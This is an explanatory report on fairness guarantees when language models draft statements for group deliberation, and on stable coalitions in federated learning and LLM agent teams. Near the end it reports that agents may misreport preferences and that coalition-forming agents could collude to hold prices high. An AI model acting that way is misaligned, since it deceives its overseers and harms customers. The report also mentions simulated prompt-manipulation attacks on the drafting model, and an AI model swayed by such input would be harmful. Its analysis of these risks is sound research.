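In August 2024, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents four open questions about abortion. The participants also summed up their position in three sentences and rated five example statements on a scale from "very poorly" (0) to "exceptionally" (6). GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was used both to predict participants' ratings and to write new statements. When the researchers withheld one of a participant's ratings, GPT-4o's prediction was off by 0.93 points on average. It was worse at writing a statement for the 20 best-matched people in a larger group, because it struggled to identify people who could agree. The researchers therefore used a clustering algorithm to propose groups,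 had GPT-4o write a statement for each, and kept the statement with the best predicted ratings.

Three of the five resulting statements were pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship.

A fresh sample of 100 residents then rated the slate, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", compared with 78 for a baseline slate that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt containing all the responses. The largest coalition that could object to the new slate had five members, compared with nine for the baseline. A slate violates BJR only if such a coalition has at least 20 members.

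That check covered only objections in favour of statements on the other slate, so there could still be a violation involving a better statement that was on neither. The baseline passed the same check. On this topic a single prompt did nearly as well, and the main argument for the longer process is its guarantee, which depends on the model making no mistakes.

### Length limits and prediction errors

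Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) relaxed that assumption in a follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*. They also replaced the fixed number of statements with a budget of B words, so a statement of c words needs c × n/B supporters. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, the majority opinion gets nine tenths of the text.

The process starts at the highest rating level and works down. At each level, it searches for statements that as many of the remaining people as possible would rate that highly, and adds one if it has enough supporters, with longer statements needing more.

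The guarantee weakens gradually as the model makes larger errors. Suppose predicted ratings can be wrong by up to 1 point. A coalition that would really give a statement a 5 may appear to give it a 4, and a person who appears to give their assigned statement a 4 may really give it a 3. A large enough coalition can therefore fall short of what it could have had by at most 2 points. Boehmer and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on this. If the model's statements also attract only 80% of the supporters that the best statement would attract, the guarantee covers only coalitions at least 1.25 times the usual minimum size.

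The allowance has to cover the largest error for any person and any statement. GPT-4o's average error in the abortion pilot was 0.93, so some errors were larger. On a short rating scale, an allowance of twice the largest error could make the guarantee very weak.

Boehmer and colleagues implemented the process with GPT-4o in a program called PROSE. They tested it on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments by 41 people about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, with a budget of about 160 words for each dataset. They then counted how many of 100 statements that PROSE had generated along the way would support a valid BJR objection to the final slate. Between 5% and 19% did, compared with 13% to 65% for slates that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt with the same information (zero-shot prompting), and the share was lower for PROSE on all four datasets.

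A separate GPT-4o prompt, which reasoned step by step before scoring, rated these slates in place of the reviewers and commenters. Boehmer and colleagues point out that its scores correlate only weakly with the predictions PROSE uses, so PROSE was not evaluated on its own predictions. But both are supposed to measure the same preferences, so the weak correlation means that at least one of them is inaccurate. A single valid objection violates BJR, so none of PROSE's four slates satisfied it exactly, based on these scores and PROSE's own assignment of people to statements.

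### Letting participants check the result

Prediction errors may also favour one side. Boehmer and colleagues warn that a model may misjudge the ratings of people with certain views, or write too few statements that express those views. Participants can also try to manipulate the model, since their words go into its prompt. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, simulated such attacks with data from a 2023 deliberation in the United Kingdom. The success of the attacks depended on the balance of opinion and the rhetoric used.

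Fish and colleagues propose a "trust, but verify" approach, in which participants would vote on the finished slate alongside statements that other participants wrote. The organisers would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a BJR violation. Otherwise, they could rerun the process or choose a slate that satisfies BJR relative to the statements in the vote. Even with a completely corrupted model, the process would then do no worse than one without AI.

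This check handles mispredicted ratings well, because it replaces them with real ones. It works less well when the model leaves out a position. If no participant has written that position down either, nobody can vote for it and the violation goes undetected. The check also requires people to rate many statements, which is some of the work the model was meant to save.

### One statement for everybody

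Sometimes a group wants a single statement of its common ground. The best-known system for writing one is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024. A language model drafts candidate statements, and the Schulze voting rule selects one. Schulze is a majority rule, so it can select a draft that nearly half the group finds intolerable.

The proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981, gives minorities a formal claim by granting each coalition a share of veto power rather than seats or places on a slate. With n voters and m alternatives, a coalition T may veto the largest whole number of alternatives below m × |T|/n. It blocks an alternative if it can veto that alternative and enough others that all its members prefer every remaining alternative to the blocked one.

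*Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) gives an example with 100 voters. Sixty rank a first, b second and c last, and forty rank b first, c second and a last. The forty may veto one alternative, because 3 × 0.4 is 1.2, and they veto a. The sixty may also veto only one, so they can veto c but cannot force the choice of a. Only b is in the veto core, although a majority prefers a. If the groups had 70 and 30 members, the 30 could veto nothing and the 70 could veto both b and c, so only a would be in the core.

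Moulin proved that the veto core is never empty. The reason is easiest to see when there is one more alternative than there are voters, and k voters may veto k alternatives. Each voter in turn strikes out their least favourite remaining alternative, until one survives. If k voters could block the survivor, they would all prefer some set of m − k alternatives to it, where m is the total number of alternatives. But each of them struck out something they liked less than the survivor, so their k strikes all fell outside that set. The set, the k struck alternatives and the survivor would then total m + 1 alternatives, one more than exist. Ianovski and Kondratev showed that the whole veto core can be computed in polynomial time, whereas even checking whether a single committee is in the committee core is hard. Other researchers have applied the veto core to federated learning, in which several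 parties train a shared model.

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues extended the idea to an unlimited supply of AI-written statements in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026). They measure the size of a set of statements by the probability that the model produces one of them. A coalition of 30% of the voters blocks a statement if all its members prefer every statement in some set to it, and that set has a probability above 70% plus a tolerance ε. Some tolerance is needed because the exact veto core can be empty when there are infinitely many statements. The smallest ε at which no coalition blocks a statement measures how far that statement is from common ground, much as the least core measures the shortfall of a division of money.

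Their algorithm draws a batch of statements from the model, then repeatedly picks a random voter to strike out the statement they like least, until one remains. The number of draws needed grows roughly with 1/ε² and does not depend on the size of the population. No method can do substantially better in the worst case, but their formula still requires about 10,800 statements for a tolerance of ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence.

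Much smaller samples were enough in their tests, which used 100 simulated voters on each of six political topics. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 mini, wrote a statement for each voter and ranked all 100 statements on each voter's behalf. Each voting rule was given only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. A veto rule similar to their algorithm chose statements with an average ε of at most 0.0014 on every topic. Schulze averaged 0.0108 on abortion, and plurality, which selects the statement with the most first places, averaged 0.0865, worse than a random choice. The veto rule was designed to do well on this measure, so its lead is less informative than its success with small samples.

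Compromise statements written by a language model also did well with mixed electorates, but much worse when all the voters were conservative. For these voters, statements on abortion from a model that was told only the topic averaged 0.28, compared with 0.18 for a random statement and 0.001 for the veto rule. Giving the model descriptions of the voters lowered its average to 0.11. Asking a model for a compromise may therefore produce one that suits the general public rather than the group in question.

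The veto rule can also be biased, because the model's mix of statements determines how much a coalition can block. If the model mostly wrote statements that a minority disliked even more than the proposed one, that minority could never find enough preferred alternatives to block it. Chooi and colleagues accept that participants must find the mix broadly acceptable. They suggest using a model without assistant training, since such models seem to be more politically moderate, or drawing participants at random and writing a statement from each one's perspective, as they did in their tests.

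### A lottery over statements

Blair and Larson's *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) builds fairness into the process of generating a statement. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The possible continuations form a tree, and each complete path through it is a statement. For each participant, a copy of the model is given that participant's opinion and assigns each token a probability. The product of these probabilities along a path is the participant's utility for that statement.

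In a lottery over statements, a coalition S of the n people controls |S|/n of the probability. It blocks the lottery if it can distribute that share over statements so that some member gets a higher expected utility than under the lottery and no member gets a lower one. This is the same as the divisible budget in the previous section, with probability in place of money, and maximising Nash welfare again gives an outcome in the core. If 60 people value only one statement and 40 value only another, the statements get probabilities of 60% and 40%, like the budget shares of the park and the library. The program can then sample a statement token by token. The probability of each next token is the total probability of the statements that begin with the text so far plus that token, divided by the total probability of all statements that begin with the text so far.

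The guarantee covers only statements in the tree, which must be small because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Blair and Larson prove that leaving out statements to keep the tree small can reduce Nash welfare by any factor. The guarantee also holds only before a statement is drawn. In the example, the statement drawn may have no value to 60 of the 100 people. Blair and Larson offer no core guarantee for a single statement, and instead search for the one that makes the least satisfied participant as satisfied as possible.

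Their utilities are also a rough proxy for agreement. Each additional token multiplies the score by a number no greater than 1, so longer statements tend to score lower. Blair and Larson compared the scores with ratings from 42 people and found that even a length-adjusted score had a somewhat low correlation with their stated agreement.

### Whether the guarantees make a process democratic

Fish and colleagues concede that taking input from everyone and treating it equally does not make a procedure democratic. They argue that the legitimacy of an AI-assisted voting rule should depend on satisfying stated principles such as BJR, as it does for other voting rules, and also on evidence that the model performs the tasks the rule assigns it.

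In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) doubt that any such procedure can establish what a people wants. They argue that the collective will has no definite content apart from the procedures used to represent it, and that each procedure contains design choices participants rarely see. They would use AI-written summaries to help people reflect on their own views and those of others, but never as binding decisions. Blair and Larson take the same position on their own method, at least until researchers understand it better.

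The two views conflict less than they seem to, because BJR is a condition on the slate chosen after the organisers have settled the question, the participants and the number of statements. A slate can satisfy BJR even if they asked the wrong question or invited the wrong people. In the abortion pilot, BJR also applied to opinions that people had formed without hearing anyone else's arguments. A slate is well suited to the role Revel and Pénigaud describe, since it leaves disagreements visible and unresolved. A single common statement is more likely to be taken for a decision, even if every coalition had its share of veto power.

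## Coalitions of machine learners and AI agents

Hospitals that train a model together can withdraw their data, and companies can stop their AI agents from working with other companies' agents. Unlike in an election, a blocking coalition might therefore really leave. Researchers have asked three different questions about such groups, and use the word "core" in all of them:

- Who should join whom? A coalition controls its members' data or skills, and blocks an arrangement if they would all rather be in a group together.
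- Which model should a fixed group train? A coalition can propose any other model, but its members may count only part of the benefit, in proportion to the coalition's size.
- How should agents divide what they earn together? A coalition controls the sum it could earn by itself.

### Who joins whom

In a hedonic game, each player cares only about which coalition it belongs to, and an outcome divides the players into separate groups. An outcome is core stable if there is no set of players who would all prefer forming a group together to staying in their current groups. It is Nash stable if no single player wants to move to another group or work alone. An outcome can meet either condition without meeting the other.

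Federated learning creates such a game. Several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. Each fits the model to its own data and sends only the resulting parameters to a coordinator, which averages them, giving more weight to parties with more data.

Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, analysed hospitals that each want to estimate an average for their own patients. Sharing reduces the random error of small samples but introduces bias, because patients differ between hospitals. Let μ be the typical variance of measurements within a hospital and σ² the variance of the true averages across hospitals. If m hospitals with n samples each share a model, their formula for each one's expected squared error simplifies to

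σ² + (μ/n − σ²)/m.

The error falls as more hospitals join if each has fewer than μ/σ² samples, and rises if each has more. In their example, μ is 10 and σ² is 1, so the threshold is ten samples. Three hospitals with 5 samples each have an error of 2 alone and 1.33 together, so they should all federate. With 25 samples each, the error is 0.4 alone and 0.8 together, so they should stay apart.

Now suppose hospitals a and b have 5 samples each and c has 25.

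| Groups | Error of a | Error of b | Error of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| a with b, c alone | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| b with c, a alone | 2.00 | 1.72 | 0.39 |
| All together | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.41 |

If all three federate, c supplies five sevenths of the data, so the shared estimate mostly reflects c's patients. Hospitals a and b do slightly better by leaving to form a pair. Hospital c would most like to federate with just one of them, but a and b would again prefer to pair with each other. The only core-stable arrangement pairs a with b and leaves c alone.

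In *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning*, Donahue and Kleinberg (2021) proved that the coalition of all players is core stable whenever no player has more than μ/σ² samples. They also proved that if no player wants to move to a group that would accept it, the total error, weighted by sample size, is at most nine times the lowest possible.

Customised models make large federations more stable. Suppose three hospitals have 30 samples each and a fourth has 300, and each can blend the shared model with its own. When all four federate, the small hospitals have an error of 0.280, compared with 0.333 alone, so none would leave by itself and the federation is Nash stable. It is not core stable, because the three small hospitals could lower their error to 0.278 by leaving together. If each hospital can choose how much weight to put on every other hospital's model, the small hospitals' error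 in the full federation falls to 0.269. The grand coalition is then always core stable, because a hospital can give an unhelpful model no weight.

These exact results cover mean estimation and linear regression. They assume that the players roughly know μ and σ², but not how far their own data differ from everyone else's.

### Which model to train

A group that has already agreed to train one model must still decide whose data it should fit best. Chaudhury, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability*, treated this as a public decision, like the spending of a shared budget. Let u_i(θ) be agent i's utility from a predictor θ, meaning a model with particular parameters. With n agents, θ is core stable if there is no other predictor θ′ and no coalition S for which

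(|S|/n) × u_i(θ′) ≥ u_i(θ) for every member i of S,

with a strict inequality for at least one member. Two of three hospitals therefore need a model that gives each of them at least 1.5 times its current utility before they can block.

This condition is better understood as a rule for sharing influence over one model, since it does not show that the group will stay together. Two hospitals that could each raise their utility by 40% with a model of their own would have a good reason to leave, but they do not count as a blocking coalition. Some discount is unavoidable if the agents want incompatible things. For example, if n agents' utilities always add up to 1 and each agent would get 1 under its favourite model, some agent must get 1/n or less.

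Utility here is a constant M minus the agent's average loss (its prediction error), where M is slightly above the agent's largest possible loss. Whether a coalition blocks can depend on M. Suppose a model gives two of three hospitals a loss of 10 each, and another model would reduce it to 1. If M is 11, each hospital's utility would rise from 1 to 10, and they block. If M is 100, it would rise only from 90 to 99, and they do not. Allowing a few terrible models raises M, which can make a mediocre model core stable.

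Chaudhury and colleagues proved that a core-stable predictor exists under two main conditions. First, utilities must change continuously with the model's parameters. Second, for any positive weights on the agents, the predictors with the highest weighted total utility must form a convex set, so that any blend of two best predictors is also best. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees a predictor θ for which the sum of the ratios u_i(θ′)/u_i(θ) is highest when θ′ = θ. The sum there is n, the number of agents, so it never exceeds n. To block θ, a coalition S would need a θ′ that gives each member a ratio of at least n/|S| and at least one member more, which would push the sum above n.

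Linear and logistic regression meet the conditions, and maximising Nash welfare, the product of the agents' utilities, finds a core-stable predictor. The training method CoreFed does this by giving more weight to updates from agents with low utility.

Neural networks can violate the convexity condition because two networks with very different parameters can perform equally well while a blend of them performs badly. Training may also stop before it reaches the best network. For neural networks, Chaudhury and colleagues could therefore guarantee only that no coalition would greatly prefer another model with similar parameters.

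Chaudhury, Murhekar and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Federated Learning via the Proportional Veto Core*, showed that a better proof could not remove this obstacle in general. In their example, each model is a number between 0 and 1. One agent's utility is 1 at model 0 and falls smoothly to zero before the midpoint, and the other agent's utility is the mirror image. Every model therefore gives at least one agent zero utility, so no method can guarantee every agent any positive fraction of its best possible utility.

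The 2022 experiments compared CoreFed with FedAvg, the standard averaging method, on census records, handwritten digits and small photographs. In one test on the photographs, FedAvg gave three agents utilities of 0.25, 3.25 and 3.46, and CoreFed gave them 1.63, 3.17 and 3.32. The first agent's utility was more than six times as high under CoreFed. A single agent out of three needs only a threefold gain to block, so the FedAvg model is not core stable. The differences were smaller in the other five comparisons. Among these, a coalition could block the FedAvg model in favor of CoreFed's only on the census records, because all three agents gained a little.

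The researchers checked CoreFed by adding up the ratios of FedAvg utilities to CoreFed utilities. The sum was below n every time, so no coalition could block CoreFed's model in favour of FedAvg's. The check does not rule out that a coalition could block it in favour of another model.

The 2024 paper replaces utilities with rankings. It uses the proportional veto core, in which each coalition may veto a share of the options in proportion to its size. A model that is in this core, up to a small tolerance, then exists under very mild conditions, which ordinary neural networks satisfy, and the choice of M no longer matters. But a model's rank depends on the share of possible parameter settings it beats. Most parameter settings of a neural network are useless, so a network could beat 70% of them and still be poor. The training method, Rank-Core-Fed, therefore applies the veto core only to a sample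 of models similar to one that already performs well. In tests with about 100 agents, it achieved similar total utility to FedAvg and CoreFed and did better on the paper's fairness measures.

### Estimating stable payments

When agents can pay one another, the games with money from the start of this report apply directly, but the number of coalitions makes the core hard to compute. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues, 2024) estimates payments in the least core, which are the payments that make the largest shortfall of any coalition as small as possible.

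Their basic step raises the payments to an underpaid coalition, then takes the excess back equally from all players. For example, suppose three players earn 100 together and 60 in any pair, and the payments start at 50, 30 and 20. Players 2 and 3 receive 50 between them, which is 10 too little, so each gets 5 more. The payments now add up to 110, so each of the three players gives back about 3.3. Players 2 and 3 are left with about 53.3, which closes a third of the gap. Repeating the step moves the payments towards 40, 35 and 25, which is in the core. The full method corrects for a random batch of coalitions at a time. It also raises the allowed shortfall when coalitions remain underpaid and lowers it when they do not.

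Gemp and colleagues tested the method on voting games with 100 players, in which a coalition earns 1 if its members' combined weight reaches a threshold. Such a game has about 10³⁰ coalitions. They compared it with an earlier method by Yan and Procaccia, which also samples coalitions but then solves a linear program. Given the same computing time, the new method usually found payments with a smaller maximum shortfall, though the earlier one sometimes did better when the threshold was near half the expected total weight. The shortfall was measured on 50,000 sampled coalitions, so it could be much larger for a coalition outside the sample.

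They also used the method to value training data. Each data point is a player, and a coalition's value is the quality of a model trained on those points alone. Least-core payments can serve as prices that keep data providers from withdrawing. To compare these payments with Shapley values, the researchers removed the points each method valued most and retrained the model. Removing the points with the highest least-core payments worsened the model more on house prices and breast cancer records, while removing those with the highest Shapley values worsened it more on human comparisons of chatbot answers. This test compares how well the two methods find influential data, but it doesn't check whether any provider would accept the price.

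*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a 2026 paper on game theory and reinforcement learning, offers a way to choose between the Shapley value and the core for AI agents. The Shapley value suits training because small changes in coalition values cause only small changes in the reward. The core suits a group of agents whose different owners could withdraw them.

### Experiments with language-model agents

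In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran 2,400 episodes in which six agents sorted themselves into groups to answer questions. The agents used 2024 versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. In each round, the agents compared their current group with the alternatives, and one agent could move. An episode counted as stable if it reached a grouping within 30 rounds from which no agent preferred to move.

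This happened in 41.8% of episodes when the researchers asked the agents only for their preferences, and in 58.4% when the agents reasoned step by step. It rose to 73.2% with a prompt that took them through each group's skills, gaps, likely performance and coordination costs. These figures measure Nash stability. The paper also defines core stability, but the researchers did not test whether several agents would gain by leaving together.

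The researchers also tested stability by asking the agents whether they wanted to move, rather than by comparing what they would earn. In their model, a group's value is the average of its best scores on three skills, minus a coordination cost of 0.15 × |S|^1.3, and members share it equally. By that formula and the published scores, every agent gets at least 0.51 alone and less than 0.20 in any larger group, so working alone is the only arrangement that is stable in either sense. Yet in an episode the paper presents as stable, an agent joined two others because it expected their skills to complement its own. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the longer prompt made agents' answers more consistent than that it helped them find stable groups. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports the same 73.2% and 58.4% for tests with 4, 8 and 16 agents, which is hard to reconcile with an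 experiment on six.

Hua, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Coop*, studied payments between agents. In their simplest game, one agent must pull a lever and lose 1 so that another can go through a door and collect 10. Together they gain 9 if both act and nothing if neither does, so the Shapley value gives each 4.5, and the agent at the door should pay the other 5.5. Agents running on the model DeepSeek-V3 failed without negotiation and succeeded only some of the time with ordinary negotiation. When prompts also led them to estimate their contributions, they cooperated and divided the gain roughly as the Shapley value would.

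The core contains the even split and every other split that leaves neither agent with a loss. The experiments tested Shapley payments and cooperation but did not test whether larger groups would hold together. The paper's formula for finished tasks also differs from the Shapley value, which averages an agent's contributions to coalitions of every size. The formula uses only the agent's contribution to the full team. In the lever game, it would credit each agent with 9, and these credits would add up to twice the total available.

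In a simulated software company, most roles received rewards close to their measured contributions. But on one task, the chief technology officer and the programmer each received 25% of the reward, although the officer did an estimated 5% to 12% of the work and the programmer an estimated 31% to 47%.

Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Internet of Agentic AI*, proposed a method for organisations to assemble teams of agents across a network. They require only that the reward cover each organisation's costs, and assume that an organisation earns nothing if it stays out. Their condition therefore does not test for core stability or the Shapley value. If three members of a team of four could do the task by themselves, they might gain by dropping the fourth and keeping its share of the reward, and the condition would not detect this.

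### Do the assumptions fit AI agents?

Gemp and colleagues note that cooperative game theory assumes fully binding contracts. A blocking coalition needs them too, because its members must trust one another to share what they earn after leaving. Software can help by holding a reward and releasing it according to an agreed formula, and Guo and colleagues cite a system that uses a blockchain to verify such payments. But a program can enforce only the terms it can check, so it can pay for a finished file but may not be able to tell whether an agent did careful work.

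The theory also assumes that everyone knows what each coalition could earn. Designers can measure these values by running copies of the same agents on the same task in every possible team, which is rarely possible with people. But this works only for small groups, and the values may change with the next task. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (Eslami, 2026) simulates a program that chooses which agents to call. The program achieved 99.5% of the best possible utility under the paper's standard assumptions, but as little as 66% when the value estimates were noisy or agents' contributions did not diminish as the team grew. If designers ask the agents for their preferences instead, an agent may misreport them to influence which coalitions others end up in. Guo and colleagues assume that agents answer truthfully.

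The third assumption is that a coalition's value depends only on its own members, as in the standard model that *From Necklaces to Coalitions* (2026) describes. This is often false for agents with overlapping skills. Suppose two agents can each complete the same job, for which a client will pay 10. If we assign a value of 10 to each agent alone and to the pair, the core is empty, because each agent must receive at least 10 but the client will pay only once. If we instead count only what an agent can be sure of earning alone when the other competes for the job, that may be nothing, and every split of the 10 is then in the core.

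Overlapping skills also weaken the case for using Shapley payments to keep a team together. The Shapley value of a convex game is always in the core, but Eslami points out that this guarantee does not carry over to agents with overlapping skills, because each tends to add less as the team grows.

Even if all three assumptions hold, a stable coalition can harm those outside it. In an example from Donahue and Kleinberg's 2021 paper, three players have 1, 8 and 15 samples. Their total error is lowest when the two smaller players federate, but the smallest and largest players both do better by federating with each other. If they do, the middle player's error rises from 1.14 to 1.25, and it cannot form a blocking coalition because neither of the others would benefit from joining it.

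The harm could be greater if AI agents sold goods for competing companies and agreed to keep prices high. Dividing the extra profit in a way that is in the core would make their agreement more durable, at their customers' expense. Guo and colleagues warn that the ability to form coalitions could help language-model agents collude, and call for transparency about deployed systems. Adding the customers to the game as players would protect them only if they controlled something the sellers needed, such as the option to buy elsewhere.
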